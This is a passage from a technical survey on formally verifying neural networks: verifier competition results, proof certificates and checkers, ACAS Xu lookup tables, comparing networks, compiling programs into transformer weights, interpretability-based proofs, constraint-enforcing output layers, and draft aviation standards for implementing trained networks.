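| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
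| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, most weights ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone explains little of this. The tools had no trouble with the largest network, partly because some of its queries change only a few pixels, while α,β-CROWN failed to settle more than a third of the queries about the small transformers. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more units that can be either positive or negative. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, the two leading tools settled all 120 queries,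 but PyRAT settled only 94.

An engineer can't treat 94% as the chance of getting an answer about a new network, because participants vote on which benchmarks to include and the people who propose them often remove queries that are too easy. For the classifier with 200 classes, the proposers had discarded every image that a basic linear relaxation could handle.

The results also give a reason to distrust the verifiers. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which returned one. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running it, but they can detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same query. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had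 removed nearly all the images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT may therefore be much better at transformers, or it may be reporting false proofs, and the organisers cannot tell which from the competition.

The tool in second place, Vibecheck, makes the question of trust more pressing because its developers produced it in two months with the programming agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 queries, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. People may soon rely on many verifiers whose code nobody has read closely, and they will need some other reason to believe the results.

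### Certificates for a verdict

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that a counterexample is its own proof, since anyone can run it through the network to check it. The claim that no counterexample exists needs a certificate, which the verifier Marabou can produce.

The car shows what such a certificate contains. In the case z ≥ 0, the deviation is −0.1·x1 + 0.2·x0. A counterexample with too low an output would therefore need 0.1·x1 − 0.2·x0 to be at least 1.25. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers 0.1 and 0.2. A checker multiplies the known limit x1 ≤ 3.25 by 0.1 and the known limit −x0 ≤ 3.25 by 0.2, and adds the results:

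0.1·x1 − 0.2·x0 ≤ 0.325 + 0.65 = 0.975.

Since 0.975 is less than 1.25, there is no such counterexample. The checker does two multiplications and an addition, and how the solver found the multipliers doesn't matter. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

A full certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split on the sign of a unit, and each leaf holds the multipliers that rule out that case. The tree may also contain small lemmas about bounds, for example that a unit whose input is at most 1 outputs at most 1. Sometimes no split is necessary. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy network whose output is y = 2·v2 − v1, where v2 is at most 1 and v1 is at least 0. With these bounds, the equation limits y to at most 2, so the checker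 needs no other equation to show that y never reaches 4.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time needed to check one leaf grows only linearly with the number of non-zero entries in the conditions and the length of the numbers. The difficulty is the number of leaves, which depends on how often Marabou splits. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units. A certificate can therefore take up a lot of memory even for a small network.

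*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports the first large trial. Marabou produced certificates for 113 queries, with over 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected only 77 leaves. But a certificate fails if any of its leaves is rejected, and only 97 of the 113 passed. A rejected leaf means that the recorded multipliers failed to rule out a counterexample, not that one exists. The certificates also leave out Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before the recording starts, so the checker wouldn't catch a mistake there.

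The checker in that trial was a C++ program that calculated with rounded numbers, so it needed checking too. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it to use exact numbers in Imandra, an industrial system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved the relevant form of the Farkas lemma, and that multipliers which pass the check show that the query has no solution. They also proved several supporting facts about the tree, including some about whether the splits cover every case, but left a proof of the whole checker to future work. Their version is more reliable than the C++ program but somewhat slower.

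CompCert assigns registers in the same way, except that here the proof of the checker's correctness is still incomplete. Few verifiers produce certificates. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) identified only Marabou, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that only some of Marabou's features work when it produces certificates. The organisers of the annual competition name proofs from every tool as a long-term goal.

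Researchers have since proposed formats that do not depend on one solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has untrusted solvers export their multipliers as exact fractions. *TorchLean* (2026) defines the network itself in the proof assistant Lean and uses the same definition to run it and to compute bounds on it, so nobody has to trust a translation between the two.

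### Proving the verifier correct

Instead of checking each verdict, one can prove the verifier correct once. Compilers present the same choice, between translation validation, which checks each compilation, and a proof of the compiler itself. A mature verifier is a large program that uses many libraries, and Desmartin and colleagues consider a direct proof of one close to infeasible. Proving its most important part correct may still be feasible.

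Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, attempt this for VERAPAK, a verifier that splits the input region into boxes. VERAPAK keeps a queue of boxes whose status is unknown. It takes one out and passes it to another verifier. If that verifier can't decide, VERAPAK cuts the box into smaller ones and adds them to the queue. In one example, it divides each side of a 10-by-8 rectangle into four, giving 16 boxes.

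If the cutting procedure lost a box, VERAPAK could report a region as safe without having examined all of it. If a box lay across the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, the other verifier might return "unknown" every time, and VERAPAK might keep cutting forever. Davis and colleagues modelled the procedure in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it is correct and always stops. Their model allows the other verifier to return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" at any point, so the proof that the loop stops holds for any verifier an engineer plugs in.

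The theorem assumes that the other verifier's answers are right, and it applies to a Dafny model that uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK itself is a Python program that rounds. To address that difference, Davis and colleagues test the Python program against the conditions in the Dafny model. A certificate from Marabou would cover only one query, but it would hold even if the solver's code contained mistakes.

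### ACAS Xu and its lookup table

Researchers have been checking the ACAS Xu networks for longer than any others. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the networks replaced a reference lookup table because tables of that size are hard to store on certified avionics hardware. Compressing the table into networks loses information, so a network's advice can differ from the table's.

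Engineers wrote ten properties the networks should have. Verifiers check four of them on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for the 186 queries in the results table above. When researchers first tried these queries, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled every query within a 116-second limit. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 queries in less than three seconds.

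The 47 refuted queries show that the networks break some of the engineers' own rules. A counterexample alone does not show why, so the engineer has to look up the same situation in the original table. If the table gives the same bad advice, either the table or the property is wrong. If the table's advice is good, the compression introduced the error. The 139 proofs cover only what the ten properties mention and do not establish that the networks agree with the table elsewhere. They also concern single pieces of advice, which is why Bak and Tran could still find whole encounters that ended in collision.

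One response is to keep part of the table. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which reduces the memory needed while ensuring that the compressed data remain correct. It compares the network with the table in advance and stores the table's entries wherever the network fails the comparison. In flight, the software uses a stored entry if there is one and the network's advice otherwise.

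The memory saved depends on how often the networks and the table disagree. Suppose the networks need a thousandth as much memory as the table and give the wrong advice for 2% of its entries. The stored exceptions then need twenty times as much memory as the networks, but the whole hybrid is still nearly fifty times smaller than the table.

If the software rounds every situation to the nearest table entry before running the network, the comparison needs no solver, because the table is finite and a computer can run the network on every entry. If the network receives unrounded measurements, the engineer needs a proof for the whole box around each entry and has to store an exception wherever the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

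A hybrid built this way comes close to the exact preservation that a compiler proof establishes. It gives the same advice as the table in every case, so any safety argument about the table, including one about whole encounters, also applies to the hybrid. The guarantee does not depend on how well the network is trained, because with a badly trained network the hybrid would need more exceptions and more memory but would still give the same advice.

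### Comparing two networks

Most components have no lookup table, but an engineer who retrains or compresses a network can compare the new network with the old one. Cordeiro and colleagues call two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε, and top-k equivalent if they agree on the k highest-ranked classes. Either property can be local, for only inputs near known examples, or global, for all inputs.

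The two networks for the car have factors 0.9 and 0.85. If a verifier bounds each one separately with intervals, it gets output ranges of −9.75 to 8.775 and −9.75 to 8.2875, which prove only that the outputs differ by at most 18.525. If it compares the networks unit by unit, the ReLU(−z) terms cancel and the difference is 0.05·ReLU(z), which is at most 0.4875. VeryDiff and similar tools get their advantage from this kind of cancellation. The method works well when the networks have the same structure and similar weights, as after light retraining. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may compute nearly the same function with entirely different units, so little cancels.

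An equivalence proof can extend an older result to a new network. The network with factor 0.9 deviates from the control law by at most 0.975, which leaves 0.275 of the tolerance. Any network that differs from it by less than 0.275 everywhere therefore also satisfies ψ. With a factor of 0.88 the difference is at most 0.195, so the old proof is enough. With 0.85 the difference can reach 0.4875, so the engineer has to check ψ directly.

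Progress on such queries has been quick. Alberti and colleagues found that every verifier they tried ran out of time when comparing two small networks. The 2026 competition included 50 queries called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", a name that suggests pairs of networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50, proving 46 and finding counterexamples to the other 4, and PyRAT proved 40.

### When the check does not succeed

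An engineer who gets a counterexample should run it through the network to confirm it, then check whether it breaks the requirement on the whole system. For the car with the factor 0.85, for example, readings of x1 = 3.25 and x0 = −3.25 can occur only if the car went from 3 to −3 and the sensor was off by 0.25 outwards both times. The car's next position is s + e − 2e′ + d, where s is the wind shift, e and e′ are the sensor errors and d is the deviation. In this case, that equals s + 0.25 + 0.5 − 1.4625, or s − 0.7125. Since s is at most 1 in either direction, the car ends up within 1.72 of the centre, well inside the road.

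In fact, this network never drives the car off the road. Its deviation is −0.15z, and z contains the same sensor errors that move the car. With p and p′ for the previous and present positions, the next position for positive z is

s + 0.85·(e − 2e′) − 0.15·(p − 2p′).

The car's distance from the centre is at most 1 + 0.6375 + 1.35 = 2.9875, just under the limit of 3. For negative z the network follows the law exactly, and the distance is at most 1.75. The verifier rejected a safe network because ψ adds up worst cases that cannot occur together. Translation validators make the same kind of false rejection. The engineer can replace ψ with the sharper property that the network's output always lies between 0.85z and z, prove that this property keeps the car on the road, and run the verifier again.

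If the counterexample does break the requirement, the usual remedy is to add it to the training data and retrain. The verifier then has to check the whole region again, since the new weights may fail somewhere else. Alternatively, the car's software could use the control law instead of the network whenever z is above 8.3, which would restore ψ and affect only about 1.2% of the permitted readings.

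A timeout leaves it unknown whether the property holds, and the safe policy is CompCert's, which is to treat an unfinished check as a failed one. For one photograph classifier in the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 60.3% of the test images robust and ran out of time on another 14.3%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true share of robust images is between 60.3% and 74.6%, but only 60.3% is guaranteed. If a controller must satisfy ψ on its whole region, a partial proof is not enough. The engineer can divide the region to find which parts remain unproved and use a fallback there, try another verifier, or train a network that is easier to verify.

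An engineer should also check a proof that finishes suspiciously fast, because the property may be vacuous. If the limits for x0 were swapped, so that the query required readings above 3.25 and below −3.25, no input would qualify and the verifier would correctly report no counterexample. To detect this, the engineer can delete the condition on the output and run the query again. The verifier should find an input immediately. If it finds none, the input region is empty.

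A property can also be too weak without being empty, like the ACAS Xu rule that a network could satisfy by always advising "strong left". Running the same query on deliberately bad networks exposes this. If a useless network passes, the property needs strengthening before a proof of it is useful. For the car, a network that always returns 0 deviates from the law by up to 9.75, so it fails ψ.

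## Building or finding structure that a proof can follow

A network verifier has to consider many combinations of signs because its query contains no information about what each unit is for. A compiler proof avoids that search because each piece of source code corresponds to its own piece of compiled code. An engineer can create such a correspondence by compiling a program into a network's weights, or look for one after training. They can also extract a program from the network and reason about the program, or choose an architecture that has the required property whatever its weights are.

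### Compiling a program into weights

Most of this work concerns transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and two kinds of layer alternately add to these lists. A feed-forward layer is a small ReLU network that processes each position separately. An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of numbers from other positions, with weights computed from exponentials of scores.

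The language RASP, from *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), has operations that match these layers. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. "Select" marks pairs of positions that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages a value over the marked positions. The following program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

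prevs = select this position and all earlier ones

frac = average of is_x over prevs

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns this program into a transformer with 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac. A feed-forward layer computes is_x at each position. The next attention layer gives equal weight to the current position and every earlier one, and writes the average of is_x to frac. At the letter c, for example, it averages 1, 0 and 0. The model also has an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end that do nothing. They are included because the standard architecture alternates the two kinds.

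A correctness proof could follow the one for the stack code almost line by line. The relation would be that, once an operation's layer has run, the place reserved for that operation contains its result at every position. If the relation is true of an operation's inputs, the operation's block of weights makes it true of the result, and it stays true because no other operation writes to that place. The proof would need one case for elementwise operations and one for selecting and aggregating.

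The attention case holds only approximately, because an exponential is never 0, so every position gets some weight. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, which gives an unselected token about e⁻¹⁰⁰ (4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times the weight of a selected one. Feed-forward blocks can also introduce errors when they approximate a numerical function. But the vocabulary and input length are finite, so each variable has finitely many possible values, and an engineer could check the error at each one.

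The source language has to be limited to what attention can do. Suppose a programmer wants to select positions that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the two scores gives 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does. After the multiplication by 100, positions that meet both conditions outweigh those that meet only one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the average effectively ignores the latter, although all should count equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no choice of attention scores fixes this while the inputs to the two conditions are stored separately. Tracr therefore does not allow such combinations, and the programmer has to rewrite the program without them.

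Later compilers accept other kinds of programs and target other models. *ALTA* (2024) supports many deterministic algorithms but has limited support for arithmetic and none for probabilistic outputs. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that RASP and Tracr assume biases in the feed-forward layers, fixed position codes and no normalisation between layers, and that current architectures violate these assumptions. It compiles exact circuits into pretrained language models by formula, without gradient descent.

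*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends a compiler that had put a processor into the language model Qwen3.5-4B. The new version embeds a second network, trained within the host's numerical limits so that the host can reproduce its calculations exactly. The compilation preserves the inner network's semantics, so a proof about that network would carry over to its compiled copy.

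Compiling requires that somebody already have the program. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) finds the approach limited in the size of programs and the variety of operations, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will compile a full language model this way. Where a program exists, running it directly is usually better. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, every language model wrote ordinary programs that scored higher at the games than the networks whose weights it wrote.

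### Training compiled weights further

Training compiled weights to improve them does not, in general, preserve the proof, because the proof depends on what each place in the network holds. Lindner and colleagues tested a mild form of training in which they froze all the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that compresses the list of numbers at each position. They also penalised any difference from the original values at each layer. The letter-counting model shrank from 14 numbers per position to 6 without getting worse.

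A compiled sorting program stayed almost perfectly accurate too, but its layers no longer computed the same values. The original marks each token's target position by setting one of several entries to 1, while the trained version appears to store the position as a single number. A proof that relied on the original encoding would not apply to the trained network, even though tests of the output show hardly any change. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) uses training to transfer RASP algorithms into a pretrained language model, and the evidence that they transfer intact is also experimental.

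The guarantee can still hold after training if the proof allows for some change to the network and training stays within that limit. For the car, let z = x1 − 2·x0 as before. The network ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z exactly, so it is a compiled version of the control law. Suppose training changes only the two output weights, from 1 and −1 to 1 + a and −(1 + b). The network then deviates from the law by a·z for positive z and b·z for negative z. Since z never exceeds 9.75 in magnitude, ψ holds whenever a and b are within 0.128 of zero. A trainer that resets any output weight that leaves its corresponding range can return only networks that satisfy ψ, but it can adjust the weights very little.

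### Proofs that follow an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained network's weights and internal values to try to work out what algorithm the network runs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward layers. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

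The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the average.

Each proof has a mathematical part and a computed part. The mathematical part shows that a certain program C gives a valid lower bound for every network of this architecture:

for every network M: C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M.

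The computed part is a run of C on the particular network. C plays the role of a proved checker, and the length of its run is the length of the proof. Running the network on every input is one possible C, which gives the exact accuracy but takes longest. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
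| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst cases over groups of smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder sums of worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path as well | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network returns 40 on 10, 10, 40, 7 and on 25, 25, 40, 7, then it also returns 40 on 10, 25, 40, 7. One check therefore covers many inputs, much as one case of an induction does. The saving grows with the length of the input, since each added number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, while the number of cases in this proof grows far more slowly.

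The third strategy groups the smaller numbers and assumes the worst case for each group. It relies on attention rising with size, which is part of the explanation. Its bound is half as large if the proof adds up worst cases that cannot occur together, as interval bounds did for the car. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by first moving the part that two terms share into one of them.

These theorems are weaker than ψ in one respect, because they give a lower bound on the share of correct answers and so allow some wrong ones. The networks do make mistakes, so it is impossible to prove that every answer is correct. A controller that must satisfy ψ everywhere would need a bound of 100%.

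### When the explanation is incomplete

Explanations of trained networks are almost never exact. In the maximum-finding networks, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the remainder is not zero. A proof can still rely on an inexact explanation if it bounds everything the explanation leaves out, on every input the proof covers, and if the property would hold even with an error as large as that bound.

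The car network with the factor 0.9 meets both conditions. The explanation "it computes z" is slightly wrong for that network, but the error is at most 0.975, within the tolerance of 1.25. The network with the spike doesn't meet both conditions. Its extra units return 0 for about 98% of the values of x0, so the same explanation would pass a test that required agreement on 90% of inputs. But a proof has to include the spike at its full height of 2, so the proof fails, as it should.

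An unexplained part can ruin a proof even when its actual effect is small. The spike is a sum of three units whose separate contributions can reach 92, −180 and 88. A proof that used only these limits would have to allow for a deviation of 180 in either direction, although the true value lies between 0 and 2. Gross and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to save time by simplifying each of the matrices that produce the attention scores. The individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice.

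Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, built a checker that treats an explanation as distinct from a proof. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The checker receives the weights and an explanation, which labels each unit with its supposed role. It builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network. Then it bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead on an input is larger than this bound, the real network must be right on that input.

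The idealised network is symmetrical in that its score for a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate differs from the right one. The right answer's lead over the other candidates is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs, and one run is enough to find it. The proof follows this symmetry in place of the source program that a compiler proof would follow.

If someone gives the checker a false explanation, the idealised network will be far from the real one and the bound will be weak but still true. Over 100 networks, the checker took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues then found that many of the networks it failed on do not work as the explanation describes.

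They also tested an earlier explanation, which correctly identified groups of inputs on which a unit's weights are nearly constant. It did not determine what the constants were or how the units worked together, and it gave a bound of 0% for every network. An explanation can therefore be true but omit details that a proof needs. A bound of 0% is not evidence that a network is wrong, since brute force showed these networks to be essentially perfect.

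### How far these proofs have scaled

Feed-forward layers were the next obstacle, because the maximum-finding networks have none. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means that they return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out, but checked the step between them only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the units approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The exact value of the integral, for a candidate answer c, is

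(2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned. This is largest when c is the right answer. Standard methods for estimating the error of such sums then bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to the number of weights, without running it on all 3,481 inputs.

People had to devise each of these proofs by hand for one task and one kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to proofs about larger models and proposes a general method. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the internal values of many layers at once as a sum of a few "features". If each feature passed through a layer independently, a proof could handle the features one by one without considering their combinations.

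In a small language model (33 million parameters) that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a unit accounts for only about 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder differently raises this to 80% but makes its descriptions about 20% less accurate. The resulting bounds are informative within a single feed-forward layer but still vacuous for the whole model, so by mid-2026 researchers had whole-model proofs of this kind only for toy networks.

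Some work on larger models uses the language of proof for weaker results. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues "certificates" for parts of language models with up to about three billion parameters. The extracted part is a copy of the original weights in another format, so extracting it reveals nothing about the algorithm. The certificate records how closely the copy matched the original on particular prompts, only two in one experiment. Andric also proved in Lean that errors in successive blocks combine by the same rule as for a chain of approximate stages. But that theorem needs an error bound that holds for every input, which measurements on prompts cannot supply, and the paper states that it offers no such guarantee.

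Other researchers prove explanations correct near particular inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find a small part of a network, called a circuit, that provably accounts for the network's behaviour throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends observations about pretrained transformers from single inputs to a neighbourhood around each one. In one of its examples, the usual gradient-based measure leads an engineer to remove the wrong one of two attention heads. These results can correct a mistaken explanation, but an engineer would need to cover the whole input region with such neighbourhoods to prove a property like ψ.

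### Extracting a program

An engineer can also turn the network into a program and reason about the program. The car network with the factor 0.9 becomes a small decision tree:

if x1 − 2·x0 ≥ 0, return 0.9·(x1 − 2·x0)

otherwise return x1 − 2·x0.

Any ReLU network can be written as a tree with a linear formula for each combination of signs of the ReLU inputs. The tree agrees with the network exactly, and ordinary methods can verify it. For an ACAS Xu network, however, the tree could have up to 2³⁰⁰ branches, so exact extraction alone does not make the proof easier.

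The same trade-off appears in transformers. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that if a fixed-precision transformer with k layers can recognise a set of strings, so can a program of depth k in C-RASP, a relative of RASP based on counting, though the program need not be short. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates trained transformers into a similar language. A proof by induction over the layers shows that the translation is exact if a linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps. But the number of variables multiplies at every layer. To find the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

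Huang and colleagues then remove everything that seems to make no difference, and both programs shrink to three lines that count the characters and pick the highest count. They accept a simplified program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs. By this standard they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network trained on short inputs also worked on longer ones, and on 9 of 14 similar tasks about recognising patterns in strings. They failed on every task where the networks did not work on longer inputs. The short programs are easy to understand, but they are no longer exactly equivalent to the networks.

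The 10% of inputs on which the network may differ from the short program matter only if the engineer installs the network. If they install the program, they can prove it correct, and the network was only a way to discover it. If they install the network, a proof about the program covers the network only on inputs where the two agree, and random sampling doesn't establish which inputs those are.

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) closes this gap for small networks that answer yes-or-no questions about objects and their relations. Its extractor divides all possible inputs into cases and computes an interval for the network's final number in each. If the sign of that number is certain in every case, the extractor writes a logical formula that provably agrees with the network on all inputs. One network returns between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for an object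 with no father and about 15.39 for one that has a father, so the extractor writes the rule "there is a y such that y is the father of x". A further check compares the formula with the target definition.

Together the two checks connect the network to the formula and the formula to the specification, as CompCert connects the proofs of its compiler passes. Exact agreement is possible because only the sign of the output matters, and the gap between −8.4 and 15.4 leaves plenty of room for numerical error. A network that returns a steering correction has no such gap, so a simple formula would normally match it only within a tolerance.

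### Properties that hold by construction

Some architectures guarantee a property for every possible setting of the weights, so training cannot break it. Suppose a network's weights are all at least 0, though its biases may have any sign. If one input rises, every weighted sum in the first layer rises or stays the same, and so does its ReLU. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network is monotone, meaning its output never falls when an input rises. This is again an induction, but over the layers of the architecture rather than anything the network has learned. With −x0 and x1 as inputs, such a network would satisfy the rule that the car steers further left when it is further to the right.

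The restriction also excludes useful functions. A ReLU network without negative weights can only compute convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input rises, so it cannot approximate a braking force that rises with speed and then levels off, even though that function is monotone. Monotonicity is far weaker than ψ, since a network that always returns 0 is monotone.

An output layer can enforce limits directly. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) uses one called HardNet. For a single output f that must lie between l and u, its formula reduces to

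f + ReLU(l − f) − ReLU(f − u),

which returns f if it is within the limits and otherwise the nearer limit. For the car, an engineer could set l to z − 1.2 and u to z + 1.2. Then ψ would hold in exact arithmetic for every input and every choice of weights, even random ones. The spike of height 2 would come out as 1.2. The theorem about the training procedure, which was out of reach for ordinary networks, becomes easy to prove.

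The engineer needs the control law at run time to compute these limits, so the network is useful only if it does something the law does not, such as steering more smoothly within the permitted band. Other properties need no reference function; the minimum braking rate in Komendantskaya's example would be a lower limit on one output. According to *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), adding HardNet's layer rules out functions that break the constraints but does not otherwise reduce the range of functions a network can approximate.

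When there are several constraints, HardNet's guarantee holds only if they are independent of one another. Suppose one constraint keeps an output between 0 and 2, and another keeps it between 1 and 3. If f is 0, the first constraint needs no correction and the second needs a correction of 1. The formula averages the two and returns 0.5, which breaks the second constraint. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction and allows any number of linear constraints, which may change with the input.

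Nonlinear constraints are harder to enforce. The output layer in *Pinet* (2025) requires the permitted outputs to form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The paths that pass an obstacle on the left or on the right don't form a convex set, because a path halfway between the two sides hits the obstacle. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly corrects the output until it meets nonlinear constraints to within any chosen tolerance, provided the constraints satisfy certain regularity conditions.

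An output layer enforces only the limits that someone gives it. The mission planner chooses among 8,640 courses of action, and its output layer assigns zero probability to any outside a certified set. A separate method determines that set, so if the method wrongly admits a dangerous action, the layer won't stop the network from choosing it.

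## Carrying the guarantee from the trained network to the running program

Once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, turning a network into a program is ordinary code generation. The frozen network N is a source with an exact meaning, and a deterministic translator turns it into C or into instructions for an accelerator, a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. The preservation equation for compilers applies again:

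for every network N and every input i: run(gen(N), i) = N(i).

If the equation holds, every property of N is also a property of the program, regardless of how the weights were obtained. The generator also has the structure that a compiler proof needs. It produces a piece of code for each layer, so a proof can have one case for each kind of layer.

The difficulty is that N(i) can mean different things, since most verifiers use real-number arithmetic, while the training software and the deployed program each round differently.

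### How aviation divides the work

Standards for airborne software assume that engineers can trace code back to requirements, which they cannot do with weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test case can exercise every part of a network's code, so the usual measures of test coverage are also uninformative. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are therefore drafting a joint standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

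The draft has a two-phase life cycle. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to a 2020 project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean. Each phase goes down from requirements to a product and back up through verification, so a diagram of the two looks like a W. In the first phase, engineers collect data, train a network and measure how well it does the task. In the second, they implement the network on the aircraft's hardware and show that it still behaves the same way.

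A document called the machine learning model description connects the phases. It records the operations, the weights and the order in which data flow between operations, but leaves out everything that matters only for training, such as the loss function. The draft requires semantics preservation only from this description onwards, where there are exact semantics to preserve. For the step from requirements to weights, it relies on evidence about the data, the training process and the network's measured performance.

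EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave an earlier target of June 2026, while the group was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also excludes aviation's two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

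EASA gives its own guidance on this step in a concept paper from March 2024. Applicants should set tolerances for the difference between the trained and the implemented network, identify every conversion after training, and verify that none has harmed the properties the network is supposed to keep. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods, such as formal methods. Engineers may change the number format during implementation if the network's behaviour stays within the tolerances. If it doesn't, they have to go back to the first phase and evaluate the changed network there.

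This guidance is not yet regulation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments in September 2026. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that the FAA, the American regulator, finds the draft standard too concerned with the development process and not enough with the deployed network itself. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence to provide for one small network, which replaces a slower conventional algorithm for suggesting cruising altitudes to pilots.

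The draft is open to interpretation on how exactly the embedded program must reproduce the trained network. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, took it to require exact reproduction. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, argue that exact reproduction is possible but usually too costly, and work out what an engineer can accept instead.

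### Four levels of detail

Model descriptions vary in how much they leave the implementer to decide. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The formula, over real numbers or integers | Number format, rounding |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is out of range | Order of operations |
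| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximation used for functions such as the exponential | Registers, special instructions |
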